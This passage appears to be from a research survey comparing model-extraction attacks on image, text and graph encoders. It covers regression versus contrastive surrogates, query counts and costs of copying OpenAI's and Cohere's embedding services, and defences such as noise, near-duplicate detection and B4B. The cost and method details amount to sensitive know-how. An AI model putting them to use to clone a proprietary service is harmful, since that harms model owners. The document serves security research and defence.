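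The strongest sign that negatives help comes from harder tasks. Wu and colleagues tested surrogates on classifying 101 kinds of food and found that StolenEncoder kept 40.0% of the victim's accuracy, while Cont-Steal kept 79.3% and their own RDA, which combines contrastive and regression terms, kept 79.8%. For 200 bird species, the figures were 44.6%, 54.9% and 57.4%. One would expect a loss with negatives to be good at telling similar classes apart. But here too the attacks differ in more than their negatives, because Cont-Steal and RDA query the victim on augmented views and StolenEncoder doesn't.

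### Sensitivity to the query images

When Sha and colleagues replaced the victim's training images with STL-10 images, accuracy fell by 0.290 for plain regression and by 0.026 to 0.041 for the other three attacks. If they had evaluated the attacks only with the victim's training data, all four would have appeared similarly strong.

Liu and colleagues also found that regression with augmentation depended little on the source of the photographs. When they copied their CIFAR-10 encoder, accuracy on traffic signs was 78.8% with a subset of its training images, 78.8% with CIFAR-10 test images and 79.4% with ImageNet images. Results for victims trained on STL-10 and on food photographs varied just as little.

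All of these query sets contain varied photographs, and narrower sets do worse. Wu and colleagues repeated the RDA attack with 2,500 images from each of four sources:

| Query images | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Traffic signs | 68.5% | 54.8% | 73.7% |
| House numbers | 63.6% | 42.0% | 68.8% |

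The surrogate trained on traffic signs was worse at classifying traffic signs than one trained on ordinary photographs, and the same was true of house numbers. Varied queries probably expose more of the victim's abilities, which helps even on tasks the queries don't cover. An attacker who doesn't know the later task would therefore do well to use a varied query set.

### Larger public encoders

Sha and colleagues also attacked three larger, publicly downloadable encoders: a ViT, CLIP's image encoder, and MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. They compared MSE regression with Cont-Steal by measuring agreement on CIFAR-10. The victims' own accuracy was about 90%. Each cell gives the agreement for regression, then for Cont-Steal.

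| Query images | ViT | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.745 / 0.967 | 0.555 / 0.712 | 0.815 / 0.889 |
| STL-10 | 0.553 / 0.942 | 0.451 / 0.624 | 0.550 / 0.905 |
| SVHN | 0.587 / 0.944 | 0.419 / 0.548 | 0.578 / 0.893 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.602 / 0.696 | 0.395 / 0.501 | 0.465 / 0.598 |

Cont-Steal won all 12 comparisons, so its advantage isn't limited to small encoders that the researchers trained themselves. But the baseline was again MSE without augmentation, so the table can't show how much of the lead comes from negatives.

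Some of the scores are surprisingly high. A surrogate trained only on house-number queries agreed with the ViT's classifier on 94.4% of images. The classifier was right on 89.6%, so the surrogate must have been right on at least 84.0%. Against a smaller victim, 50,000 house-number queries and InfoNCE gave 71.8% on CIFAR-10. A surrogate that started from pretrained weights could easily reach 84%, but the description of this test doesn't give the surrogate's network or starting weights. Without a baseline from before the first query, the 94.4% agreement is weak evidence of how much the attack extracted from the ViT.

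### Counting the queries

Contrastive attacks often need more queries than they appear to, because each new augmented view of an image the attacker has already queried is another query. The table is for an attacker who has 2,500 images and trains for 100 epochs. It shows how many queries Wu and colleagues counted for each attack on their CIFAR-10 encoder, and the surrogate's accuracy as a share of the victim's, averaged over seven tasks.

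| Attack | Queries | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 2,500 | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 82.1% |
| RDA, original image only | 2,500 | 89.8% |
| RDA, ten views per image | 25,000 | 93.7% |
| Cont-Steal, new view every epoch | 250,000 | 88.5% |

Cont-Steal beat StolenEncoder by 6.5 points but used 100 times as many queries. RDA did slightly better than Cont-Steal with one query per image, so a contrastive loss doesn't need new outputs from the victim in every epoch.

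Whether copying an encoder appears cheaper than training one from scratch can depend on whether queries are counted once per image or once per epoch. Sha and colleagues' $10 query bill, at $1 per 1,000 queries, seems to count each image only once. Adding $1.83 for training brings the cost of copying a SimCLR encoder to $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train one from scratch. If the attacker queries 10,000 images in each of 100 epochs, the total is about $1,002, or 17 times the cost of training from scratch. At that rate, the attack would be cheaper only if it ran for five epochs or fewer.

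The correction matters less when the victim was expensive to train. Copying CLIP with the 113,000 images that Liu and colleagues used would take 11.3 million queries over 100 epochs and cost $11,300 at the same rate. Training CLIP took 255,744 hours of processor time, which would cost about $750,000 at the hourly price Sha and colleagues assumed, though that price was for a newer processor.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), which studies label-only attacks on networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, uses a stricter rule. Each attacker gets 102,400 queries, and a repeat of the same input counts as a new query. Queries used to evaluate the finished surrogate don't count. Under this rule, one of the attacks can label at most 20,480 distinct inputs, a fifth of its budget. Encoder attacks would be much easier to compare if papers reported both the total number of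 queries and the number of distinct inputs, as this study does.

### The comparison at equal cost

An attacker with a fixed number of queries can use them on more images or on more views of each image. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several ways of dividing the queries.

| Total queries | Attack | Images × views | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | RDA | 500 × 5 | 65.4% |
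| 2,500 | RDA | 625 × 4 | 67.1% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 1,250 × 2 | 71.4% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 2,500 × 1 | 76.4% |
| 2,500 | StolenEncoder | 2,500 × 1 | 72.0% |
| 25,000 | RDA | 2,500 × 10 | 78.5% |
| 25,000 | StolenEncoder | 25,000 × 1 | 76.2% |

With 2,500 queries, using more images was clearly better than using more views of each image. RDA's accuracy was 11 points higher with one view of each of 2,500 images than with several views of each of 500. At 25,000 queries, RDA was tested only with ten views of each of 2,500 images. If the pattern continued, one view of each of 25,000 images would have given higher accuracy.

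RDA beat StolenEncoder at both budgets, but this doesn't establish that contrastive training is better. When Wu and colleagues replaced RDA's loss with cosine distance and kept everything else the same, the surrogate scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.4% for the full loss in the same set of runs. RDA's advantage over StolenEncoder may therefore come from its training procedure, which uses five crops of each image in every epoch.

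They left Cont-Steal out of this comparison because 2,500 queries would allow it only 25 images for 100 epochs. It could have run for fewer epochs, as in one of Sha and colleagues' experiments. With 10% of the STL-10 query images and 10 epochs, Cont-Steal reached an agreement of 0.562, compared with 0.479 for plain regression with all the images and 100 epochs. Both attacks used the same number of queries if regression queried each image once and Cont-Steal queried each image in every epoch. An augmented regression attack would have been harder to beat, since StolenEncoder reached an agreement of 0.766 with STL-10 queries.

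### Which loss did better where

Every study measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all figures below are those accuracies. The better loss in each row is the one with the higher accuracy.

| Study | Victim's training data | Query images | Queries | Regression | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1,000 | MSE 43.4% | InfoNCE 38.6% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | MSE 75.5% | InfoNCE 75.5% |
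| Dziedzic and colleagues | SVHN | SVHN | 9,000 | MSE 51.2% | InfoNCE 56.3% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50,000 | MSE 61.6% | InfoNCE 71.8% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | MSE 75.7% | InfoNCE 61.8% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | 200,000 | MSE 56.1% | InfoNCE 79.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 25,000 (2,500 images) | Cosine 80.2% | InfoNCE 74.0% |
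| Sha and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Not clear | StolenEncoder 76.7% | InfoNCE 79.7% |

The large wins for contrastive training all come from one team, which compared it with a single regression loss. In the two studies where the regression attack used augmentation and a distance other than MSE, regression won clearly in one and lost by three points in the other. The safest way to assess an interface is to run both cosine regression and InfoNCE with augmentation, tune each separately, and report the better surrogate. Testing with MSE alone could greatly understate how much an attacker can extract from the embeddings.

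The newest victims in these comparisons, ViT, MAE and CLIP, date from 2021 or earlier. In 2025, *BESA* still discussed StolenEncoder and contrastive stealing as the existing approaches, but focused on encoders whose owners alter the embeddings before returning them.

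## Text and graph encoders

In most of the image experiments, researchers copied victims they had trained themselves and judged the surrogates by training new classifiers on the surrogates' embeddings. Later work on text and graphs includes attacks on commercial models and tests that don't require a new classifier, so it can serve as a check on the image results.

In *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) moved from attacking image encoders to attacking encoders that turn a sentence into a vector. In the best case, their attack needed 40 times fewer queries than the victim had training examples. The victims were public language models, such as BERT, that the team had trained further on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one implies the other. If the ratio counts only those pairs, it excludes the far larger body of text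 used to train the public models. An attacker who starts from the same public model benefits from that text without extra queries.

Later papers disagree about how much this attacker knew. Tamber, Xian and Lin write that the attack assumed full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training data. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, write that the attacker needs only sentence pairs from any openly available source and a public model with the same output length as the victim. The test was SentEval, which trains simple classifiers on frozen sentence embeddings, much like linear probing.

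### Copying two commercial text encoders

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, attacked two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Neither company discloses how it built its model. The surrogates started from BERT base, with 110 million parameters, or BERT large, with 340 million. Each surrogate averaged BERT's last-layer outputs over all the tokens in a text, which gave a vector of 768 numbers for BERT base or 1,024 for BERT large. A linear layer then converted this vector to the length of the victim's embeddings, 3,072 for OpenAI and 1,024 for Cohere.

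The texts sent to the services came from MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of real search queries and web passages. The largest training set had about 8.7 million texts, roughly 8 million passages and 0.7 million search queries. The team included both because a service may embed them differently, as Cohere's does on request. The loss was cosine distance, which ignores vector length. This discards no information because both services return vectors of length 1.

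The attackers bought one embedding per text and used no augmentation. Regression without augmentation did badly on images, but those surrogates started from random weights and had only 2,500 pictures. The text surrogates started from a pretrained language model and trained with dropout, which sets a random 10% of a layer's values to zero at each step and makes memorising harder.

Tamber and colleagues estimated the fees at $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere, including 500,000 texts held out to decide when to stop training. At the 2024 prices of $0.13 and $0.10 per million tokens, these fees imply about 680 million tokens of text, so a tester can estimate the fee for repeating the attack on another service by multiplying its price per million tokens by 680. Renting a graphics processor at $0.74 an hour added about $77 for BERT base and $198 for BERT large, bringing the most expensive copy to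 about $286.

An attacker could have paid Cohere even less, because the company had published its model's embeddings of the MS MARCO passages for researchers.

### Retrieval as a test

Customers use these encoders mainly for search. The search system embeds every passage in a collection in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. The usual score is nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It starts from

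DCG@10 = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where i runs from 1 to 10 and relᵢ is the relevance of the passage at rank i, as judged by people. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100.

Suppose a collection has two relevant passages for a query. The victim ranks them first and third, so its DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best ordering puts them first and second, for a DCG of 1.63, so the victim scores 92 out of 100. A surrogate that ranks them second and fifth has a DCG of 1.02 and scores 62, although it retrieved both passages.

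Retrieval is more sensitive than a linear probe to distortion in the surrogate's embeddings, because no trained layer comes between the embeddings and the score. A probe can undo any invertible linear distortion, but a search system only compares the angles between embeddings, so stretching them along one direction can change which passages it returns.

Tamber and colleagues used two groups of tests. TREC-DL combines queries from 2019 and 2020 with MS MARCO passages, so it is close to the surrogates' training data. BEIR here consists of 17 other collections in areas such as biomedicine, finance and fact-checking. The table gives average nDCG@10 for the BERT large surrogates.

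| Who encodes | OpenAI, TREC-DL | OpenAI, BEIR | Cohere, TREC-DL | Cohere, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim encodes everything | 71.7 | 52.5 | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| Surrogate encodes queries only | 69.1 | 47.4 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Surrogate encodes passages only | 69.9 | 49.7 | 71.6 | 47.3 |
| Surrogate encodes everything | 68.8 | 46.7 | 71.8 | 47.1 |

Used alone, the surrogates kept 96% of OpenAI's score and 101% of Cohere's on TREC-DL, but 89% of each on BEIR. The BEIR results varied widely between collections. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 88.0 to the victim's 88.9 on finding duplicate Quora questions, but 40.0 to the victim's 54.7 on financial questions. On FEVER, which tests retrieval of evidence about factual claims, Cohere's model scored 89.0 and its copy scored 70.7. As with images, testing on data close to the query set overstates the copy's quality.

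The paper has no control in which BERT is trained on the same texts without the victims. It mentions another team's encoder, built from BERT base, which scored 55.1 on a related set of retrieval tasks where OpenAI's model scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0. A network of this size can evidently match these victims, so BERT's capacity alone doesn't explain the gap on BEIR, and a good retrieval score isn't in itself evidence that a model is a copy.

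### When the surrogate encodes only one side

The middle rows of the table are better evidence of copying because a mixed search, like a zero-shot test, compares the surrogate's embeddings directly with the victim's. Rotating the surrogate's embeddings would ruin its mixed score but not the score it gets alone. An independently trained encoder would also fail the mixed test, however good it was. The surrogates' high mixed scores therefore mean that they place texts in nearly the same positions as the victim does. Regression encourages this directly, because its targets are the victim's coordinates.

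Mixed searches usually score better than the surrogate alone because they contain fewer errors. Write the surrogate's query and passage embeddings as the victim's plus an error, h_q + e_q and h_p + e_p. Ignoring the final rescaling to length 1, their similarity is

(h_q + e_q)·(h_p + e_p) = h_q·h_p + e_q·h_p + h_q·e_p + e_q·e_p

The first term is the victim's own score and the other three are errors. If the victim encodes the passages, e_p is zero and only one error term remains.

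The mixed tests also show whether queries or passages account for more of the loss. On BEIR, Cohere's score fell by 0.9 points when the surrogate encoded the queries and by 5.5 when it encoded the passages. For OpenAI the order was reversed, with losses of 5.1 points for queries and 2.8 for passages. BERT base shows the same reversal. The paper doesn't explain it. The mix of queries and passages in the training data can't be the cause, because it was the same for both victims.

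A surrogate that encodes only queries well is still useful to some attackers. A company that has paid to embed its documents can keep those vectors, encode new queries with the surrogate, and stop paying the provider for each search.

### Training-set size and the choice of starting model

The number of answers mattered much more for OpenAI's model than for Cohere's. The table gives average nDCG@10 on TREC-DL for BERT base surrogates that encode everything.

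| Texts in the training set | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Victim | 71.1 | 71.7 |

The copy of Cohere's model reached 95% of the victim's score with 100,000 texts. At the same rate per text, the embeddings for those texts would cost about 75 cents, and the six hours of training cost $4.44. The other 8.6 million texts added 3.9 points.

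Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it, too, started from BERT. Cohere publishes a BERT tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for the model. The model also has BERT's limit of 512 tokens, and its output vectors are the same length as BERT large's. Their explanation would fit the image results, where a surrogate often did better when its design resembled the victim's.

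Embedding dimension is another possible explanation. A BERT base surrogate's outputs vary in at most 768 dimensions, which is closer to Cohere's 1,024 than to OpenAI's 3,072. The two victims also differ in training data and many other ways. Separating the causes would require training two surrogates for each victim, one starting from BERT and one from a non-BERT model.

### Cosine distance against Cont-Steal's loss

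Sha and colleagues concluded that Cont-Steal consistently beats conventional attacks on image encoders, and that its advantage grows when the attacker has little data. Tamber and colleagues tried Cont-Steal's loss on text and got the opposite result. They trained BERT base on 100,000 of Cohere's outputs and tested it on the two TREC-DL sets and four BEIR collections.

| Test | Cont-Steal's loss, τ = 0.05 | Cont-Steal's loss, τ = 0.01 | Cosine distance |
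|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL 2019 | 59.0 | 30.3 | 67.2 |
| TREC-DL 2020 | 61.0 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| TREC-COVID | 61.1 | 24.8 | 65.0 |
| NFCorpus | 29.4 | 12.4 | 33.1 |
| SCIDOCS | 12.3 | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| SciFact | 60.0 | 23.1 | 65.5 |
| Average | 47.1 | 21.2 | 52.1 |

Cosine distance performed best in every test, but the result depends heavily on the temperature τ, which Sha and colleagues hadn't specified. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 added 25.9 points. The formula suggests why. In a batch of 256 texts, each surrogate embedding has 510 negatives. If the embedding is just 0.1 more similar to its target than to each negative, the loss at τ = 0.01 is only 0.02, so training can reduce it very little further, even if the embedding is still far from its target. At τ = 0.05 the loss is 4.25, and training continues to pull the embedding towards the target.

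Tamber and colleagues tried no temperature above 0.05, so a better setting might narrow the remaining five-point gap. They accept that tuning could help, but note that the best temperature may vary with the texts, while cosine distance has no temperature to tune. They also suggest that pushing similar texts apart may do harm, but such texts should rarely appear together in random batches drawn from 100,000 texts on many topics.

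The baseline probably matters more. Cont-Steal's largest gains on images were over mean squared error without augmentation, and Wu and colleagues found that cosine regression beat InfoNCE on most image tasks too. Retrieval also exposes distortions that a trained classifier would correct. The text experiment therefore further supports cosine regression at around 100,000 queries, but Tamber and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with 8.7 million.

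### Shorter vectors and two victims at once

An attacker can drop the final linear layer after training and search with the shorter vectors that feed into it. In BERT base, these vectors have 768 numbers, compared with 3,072 in OpenAI's. When trained on the full training set, the copy of OpenAI's model averaged 53.8 on the same six tests with the shorter vectors and 53.3 with the full-length ones. The copy of Cohere's model averaged 55.3 and 55.4, respectively.

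The shorter vectors could have given different rankings from the layer's outputs. If the layer multiplies embeddings u and v by a matrix M, the dot product of the outputs is uᵀMᵀMv, while that of the shorter vectors is uᵀv. The rankings are guaranteed to match only if M preserves angles. Using the shorter vectors makes the search index a quarter of the size, with no measurable loss in quality. However, they can't be used to search passages that the victim has already embedded, because the lengths don't match.

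Tamber and colleagues also concatenated the two victims' vectors and trained one BERT large surrogate on the result. Searching with the concatenated vectors ranks documents by the average of the two victims' cosine similarities. On the six tests, the victims' concatenated vectors averaged 62.6, compared with 59.1 for Cohere alone and 60.2 for OpenAI alone. The surrogate trained on both averaged 57.7, compared with 56.7 and 55.0 for the single-victim surrogates, which is a modest gain for paying both companies. Tamber and colleagues write that this surrogate often outscores either victim alone, but it outscored both on only one test, TREC-DL 2019.

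### A graph encoder that matches text

A graph foundation model is an encoder trained on many graphs so it can handle new ones without further training. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, copied one called GraphCLIP. Its developers trained its graph encoder contrastively, so that the embedding of a node and its surroundings lies close to the embedding of a written summary of them. They kept the text encoder fixed during this training, and Xu, Qian and colleagues assume that it is a public model.

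GraphCLIP can classify nodes zero-shot by comparing their embeddings with those of class sentences such as "a paper about deep learning", much as CLIP classifies images. Xu and colleagues paired each surrogate with the original text encoder, which makes the test as strict as a mixed search.

The attacker sends nodes with their surroundings to the victim and trains the surrogate with squared error on unit-length embeddings, where squared error equals cosine distance up to a constant factor. Xu and colleagues argue that this is enough for the surrogate to match the victim closely on new nodes. If the surrogate is within ε of the victim on every queried node, and both encoders place each new node within ε of some queried node, then the surrogate is within 3ε of the victim on the new node. Their decisions can then differ only if the victim's top two classes were nearly tied.

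The assumptions are strict, and the surrogates didn't fully meet them. The table averages results over seven graphs that the victim was not trained on. The GPS surrogate is a smaller version of the victim's design, and GAT and GCN are simpler networks that combine information from neighbouring nodes.

| Encoder | Parameters | Training time | Accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
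| Victim | 128 million | 56 hours | 62.4% | – |
| GPS surrogate | 11.1 million | 5 minutes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| GAT surrogate | 2.9 million | 2.3 minutes | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| GCN surrogate | 0.95 million | 1.8 minutes | 61.8% | 80.2% |

The paper reports that the GAT surrogate lost 0.15 points of accuracy on average, but the seven scores it lists give an average loss of 0.44 points. Although both figures are small, this surrogate disagreed with the victim on 17% of nodes. The GPS surrogate agreed with the victim most often but was the least accurate, so ranking these surrogates by accuracy would put the one with the highest fidelity last.

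Xu and colleagues allowed unlimited queries in that test, then repeated the attack with 100 to 1,000 queries. The next table gives the GAT surrogate's accuracy, then its agreement with the victim, averaged over three graphs. The victim's accuracy on the same graphs was 68.0%.

| Queries | From OGBN-ArXiv (papers in 40 classes) | From Pubmed (papers in 3 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.3% / 82.9% | 53.3% / 64.3% |
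| 250 | 65.9% / 78.6% | 52.5% / 62.8% |
| 100 | 62.8% / 73.2% | 42.3% / 50.9% |

A hundred queries from the broader graph produced better surrogates than a thousand from Pubmed, although the victim had trained on both. The team concludes that similarity between the queries and the test graphs matters most. Variety may also matter, as it did for images. In another test, surrogates trained on shopping data classified academic papers in the Cora graph about as well as those trained on academic graphs.

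Such small budgets probably suffice because each node's input is already a language model's embedding of its text, which a surrogate may need to change only slightly to match the victim. A useful control would skip the graph encoder and compare that input, embedded with the public text encoder, directly with the class sentences. The main results don't include this control, so they can't show how much of the accuracy came from the victim.

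Training settings also seem to matter. The GPS surrogate's average agreement rose from 85.8% to 90.4% when the attacker could see the features of at most 10% of the nodes in each graph and had to guess the rest. Having less information shouldn't make an attack stronger, so the surrogate in the main attack was probably not trained as well as it could have been.

Xu and colleagues considered adding a contrastive loss between nodes and written summaries, but assumed the attacker had no summaries. Their main results therefore show that regression can copy zero-shot ability, but they don't show how well a contrastive surrogate would have done.

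### Text and multimodal encoders in 2026

OpenAI still sells text-embedding-3-large, one of Tamber and colleagues' two victims. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) used a newer commercial encoder, Gemini-2-Embedding, as a baseline for finding texts similar to a sample of prose. Gemini-2-Embedding scored 16.4 on nDCG@10, a specialist encoder of writing style scored 20.6, and a student trained partly from that specialist scored 21.1. The student had also been trained for search beforehand, so this is another case in which a copy's starting model helps it outperform its teacher.

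Much of the recent evidence about training on text embeddings comes from distillation, in which developers shrink models they are free to use. Two systems for searching images of document pages are trained with cosine regression alone. *NanoVDR* (2026) trains a text encoder with 70 million parameters to reproduce the query embeddings of a model with 2 billion. The small encoder then searches page embeddings made by the large one, although it was trained without images. *DistilVDR* (2026) trains separate students for queries and pages on stored teacher vectors, without negative examples or relevance labels. Both methods need only the teacher's output vectors, which an embedding service returns.

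Contrastive training hasn't disappeared, however. *Giga-Embeddings* keeps InfoNCE as its smallest model learns to match a larger model's similarity scores.

*What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) includes the control missing from Tamber and colleagues' study. It trained two small text encoders either on a large model's similarity scores or on relevance labels alone. Training on the scores raised both encoders' average nDCG@10 on the target collections by 1.8 points, closing 18% to 19% of the gap to the larger model. Training on labels alone produced no gain there and lowered one encoder's nDCG@10 on other collections by 4.1 points. A larger model's scores can therefore carry information about text that relevance labels lack, though the gains were small for encoders that could already search well.

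Some search services return neither vectors nor scores. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that even an unordered list of retrieved documents can reveal which embedding model a system uses, if the model is among a set of known candidates. The attacker runs the same query through each candidate and rules out those that retrieve different documents. This only identifies the model, but the attacker can then download it if it is public or, if it is commercial, buy that company's embeddings as training data.

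## How changes to the returned output affect each kind of surrogate

A provider that sells embeddings can shorten or otherwise alter them before returning them, but honest customers receive the altered vectors too. A change therefore protects the encoder only if it reduces a surrogate's accuracy much more than a customer's.

### Returning less of each embedding

Returning only labels is the strictest option, and it lowered the surrogate's score on CIFAR-10 by 8.6 points in Dziedzic and colleagues' comparison. But a provider that returned only labels would no longer be selling a general encoder.

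Moderately shortening the returned embeddings seems to reduce a surrogate's accuracy very little. In *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT surrogates with MSE on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, using either all 1,536 entries or only the first 1,024. Across three kinds of watermarked embedding and four text classification tasks, dropping a third of the entries never lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 points. The tasks were fairly easy, such as detecting spam, and the team didn't measure how well customers' classifiers would do with the shorter vectors.

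Rounding has little effect until it becomes coarse. Sha and colleagues found that it barely changed the accuracy of either the victim or the surrogate. Cong and colleagues truncated the embeddings, and classifiers built on them became much less accurate when the embeddings went from one decimal place to none. One encoder then scored 10% on STL-10, no better than guessing.

The number of decimal places a customer needs depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a vector has 1,536 entries and length 1, a typical entry is about 1/√1536, or 0.026. Keeping only one decimal place would turn nearly all entries into zeros.

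A provider can also keep the k largest entries of each embedding and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the embeddings (5, 4, 3) and (5, 4, 1) both become (5, 4, 0), so the difference between them is lost to both customers and surrogates. Of the changes Sha and colleagues tested, this one reduced their Cont-Steal attack's accuracy the most, but it also seriously harmed the victim's usefulness.

### Adding noise

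Random noise added to embeddings can hurt customers more than attackers. A customer trains a classifier on noisy embeddings and then gets more noise with each new image they classify. An attacker's surrogate also learns from noisy embeddings, but its own outputs have no added noise.

For regression with squared error, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the provider adds independent noise ε to each of the d entries, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected loss is then

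E‖u − (h + ε)‖² = ‖u − h‖² + dσ²

The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate's output u, so the best output is still the victim's original embedding h. If a surrogate must give the same output for 100 photographs of herons, it learns their average target, in which the noise has a standard deviation of σ/10, while a customer classifying one new photograph gets noise with the full standard deviation σ.

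Sha and colleagues' results show the same imbalance for contrastive training. They used STL-10 for both queries and testing, and raised the standard deviation from 0 to 10. This made the service useless to customers, as the victim's accuracy fell from 0.734 to 0.098, while the Cont-Steal surrogate kept some value, with its accuracy falling from 0.729 to 0.410.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested noise as a defense against a surrogate trained with MSE on 9,000 CIFAR-10 queries. The customer trained a small two-layer classifier on the returned embeddings. Each cell gives the customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by the surrogate's.

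| Standard deviation | Noise with mean 0 | Noise with mean 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% / 66.3% | 67.1% / 66.3% |
| 1 | 63.9% / 64.8% | 65.7% / 56.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% / 66.5% | 67.9% / 56.8% |
| 3 | 65.0% / 65.5% | 64.0% / 56.9% |
| 4 | 63.1% / 63.4% | 62.2% / 55.8% |

With a mean of 0, the noise affected the surrogate and the customer about equally. With a mean of 10, the surrogate lost 9.4 points at the first noise level and the customer lost 1.4. As the noise level rose further, the surrogate lost another 1.1 points and the customer another 3.5, so the gap comes from the mean rather than the randomness.

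A mean of 10 shifts every embedding by the same vector m on average. This shift needn't hurt a linear classifier, which can absorb it into its offsets:

P(h + m) + c = Ph + (c + Pm)

A constant shift doesn't remove any information from the embeddings, so the surrogate's loss of accuracy probably reflects how the team trained it. Dziedzic and colleagues describe the attacker as non-adaptive. The result is therefore weak evidence that shifted noise would protect a real service.

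Noise levels from different studies aren't comparable unless the embeddings have the same scale. In Dziedzic and colleagues' work, a customer kept most of their accuracy when the noise had a standard deviation of 4. In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) used different encoders and found that a standard deviation of about 0.5 was enough to reduce classifiers to guessing. They also report that a standard deviation of 10 lowered performance by between 15% and more than 40% for both customers and attackers. This is hard to reconcile with their result at 0.5, because a fall from 90% accuracy to guessing among ten classes is much larger.

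### Why defences for classifiers fit embeddings poorly

A classifier's provider can alter the probabilities it returns without changing the top label. If the provider replaces probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for heron, duck and gull with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, a customer who only needs the label still gets "heron", but a surrogate trained on the probabilities learns the wrong second choice. An embedding has no label to preserve, and the provider doesn't know which of the embedding's features a customer's classifier will use.

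Prediction poisoning, a defence that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed for classifiers in 2020, changes each output to mislead the surrogate's training. Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what this would require for embeddings. If the attacker uses MSE, the surrogate's weights change in the direction −Jᵀ(u − h), where J again holds the surrogate's derivatives. The provider would have to return a vector h̃ that makes −Jᵀ(u − h̃) point in a very different direction but leaves the training of the customer's classifier almost unchanged.

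The provider can't directly calculate how a change will affect the surrogate or the customer. The effect on the surrogate depends on its weights and loss, and the effect on the customer depends on the customer's classifier and labels. To estimate these effects, the provider would need to train stand-ins for both models and guess the customer's task. A change that is harmless to a customer identifying birds might ruin the embeddings for one identifying the weather.

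Other defences rely on knowing what normal queries look like. This is harder to define for an encoder, whose customers can reasonably send almost anything, than for a bird classifier, whose customers mostly send pictures of birds. Another approach makes users solve a harder computing puzzle when their queries reveal more about the model. For classifiers, it uses the class probabilities to estimate how much a query reveals, but an encoder doesn't produce class probabilities.

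### Perturbing only near-duplicate queries

Some contrastive attacks send several augmented views of each image, and a provider can look for these similar queries. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a defence that compares each new query with the user's earlier ones. If the new query is too similar to an earlier one, the provider returns random noise with a mean of 1,000 instead of the embedding.

With cosine similarity, the accuracy of an InfoNCE surrogate trained on two views per image fell from 53.1% to 41.2%, while a customer's fell from 66.9% to 65.4%. With Euclidean distance, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 44.9%, and the customer's again fell by 1.5 points. This is a better trade-off than adding noise to every answer, but it addresses only attacks that use several views. A regression attack that sends each image once doesn't produce the near-duplicates that the defence detects.

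At a cosine threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 21.3% of matching views and wrongly flagged 15.5% of unrelated queries. Raising the threshold to 0.55 reduced false alarms to 7.0% but increased misses to 34.1%.

These figures come from comparing the outputs of the victim's projection head, which the provider still has. The head works well for this because training made its outputs insensitive to augmentations. With Euclidean distance and a false-alarm rate of about 28%, the detector missed 19.3% of matching views when it used the head's outputs and 26.4% when it used the embeddings.

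False alarms could cause some customers to lose much more than the 1.5 points measured here. CIFAR-10's photographs are varied, but successive frames from a customer's security camera would include many legitimate near-duplicates.

### B4B: more noise for broader use

B4B uses the variety of a user's queries to decide how much noise to add. A customer with one task sends similar images, so the embeddings they receive should occupy a small part of the embedding space. Someone copying the whole encoder needs more varied images, whose embeddings occupy more of it.

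The provider divides the space into 4,096 buckets, using a hashing method that usually puts nearby embeddings in the same bucket. It then tracks the share E of buckets that each user has reached and adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation

σ = λ [exp(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1]

Dubiński and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶, α to 1 and β to 0.8, which makes the standard deviation about 0.0002 when a user has reached 30% of the buckets, 0.03 at 60%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. In their tests, the customers' datasets reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet images reached about 80% after 100,000.

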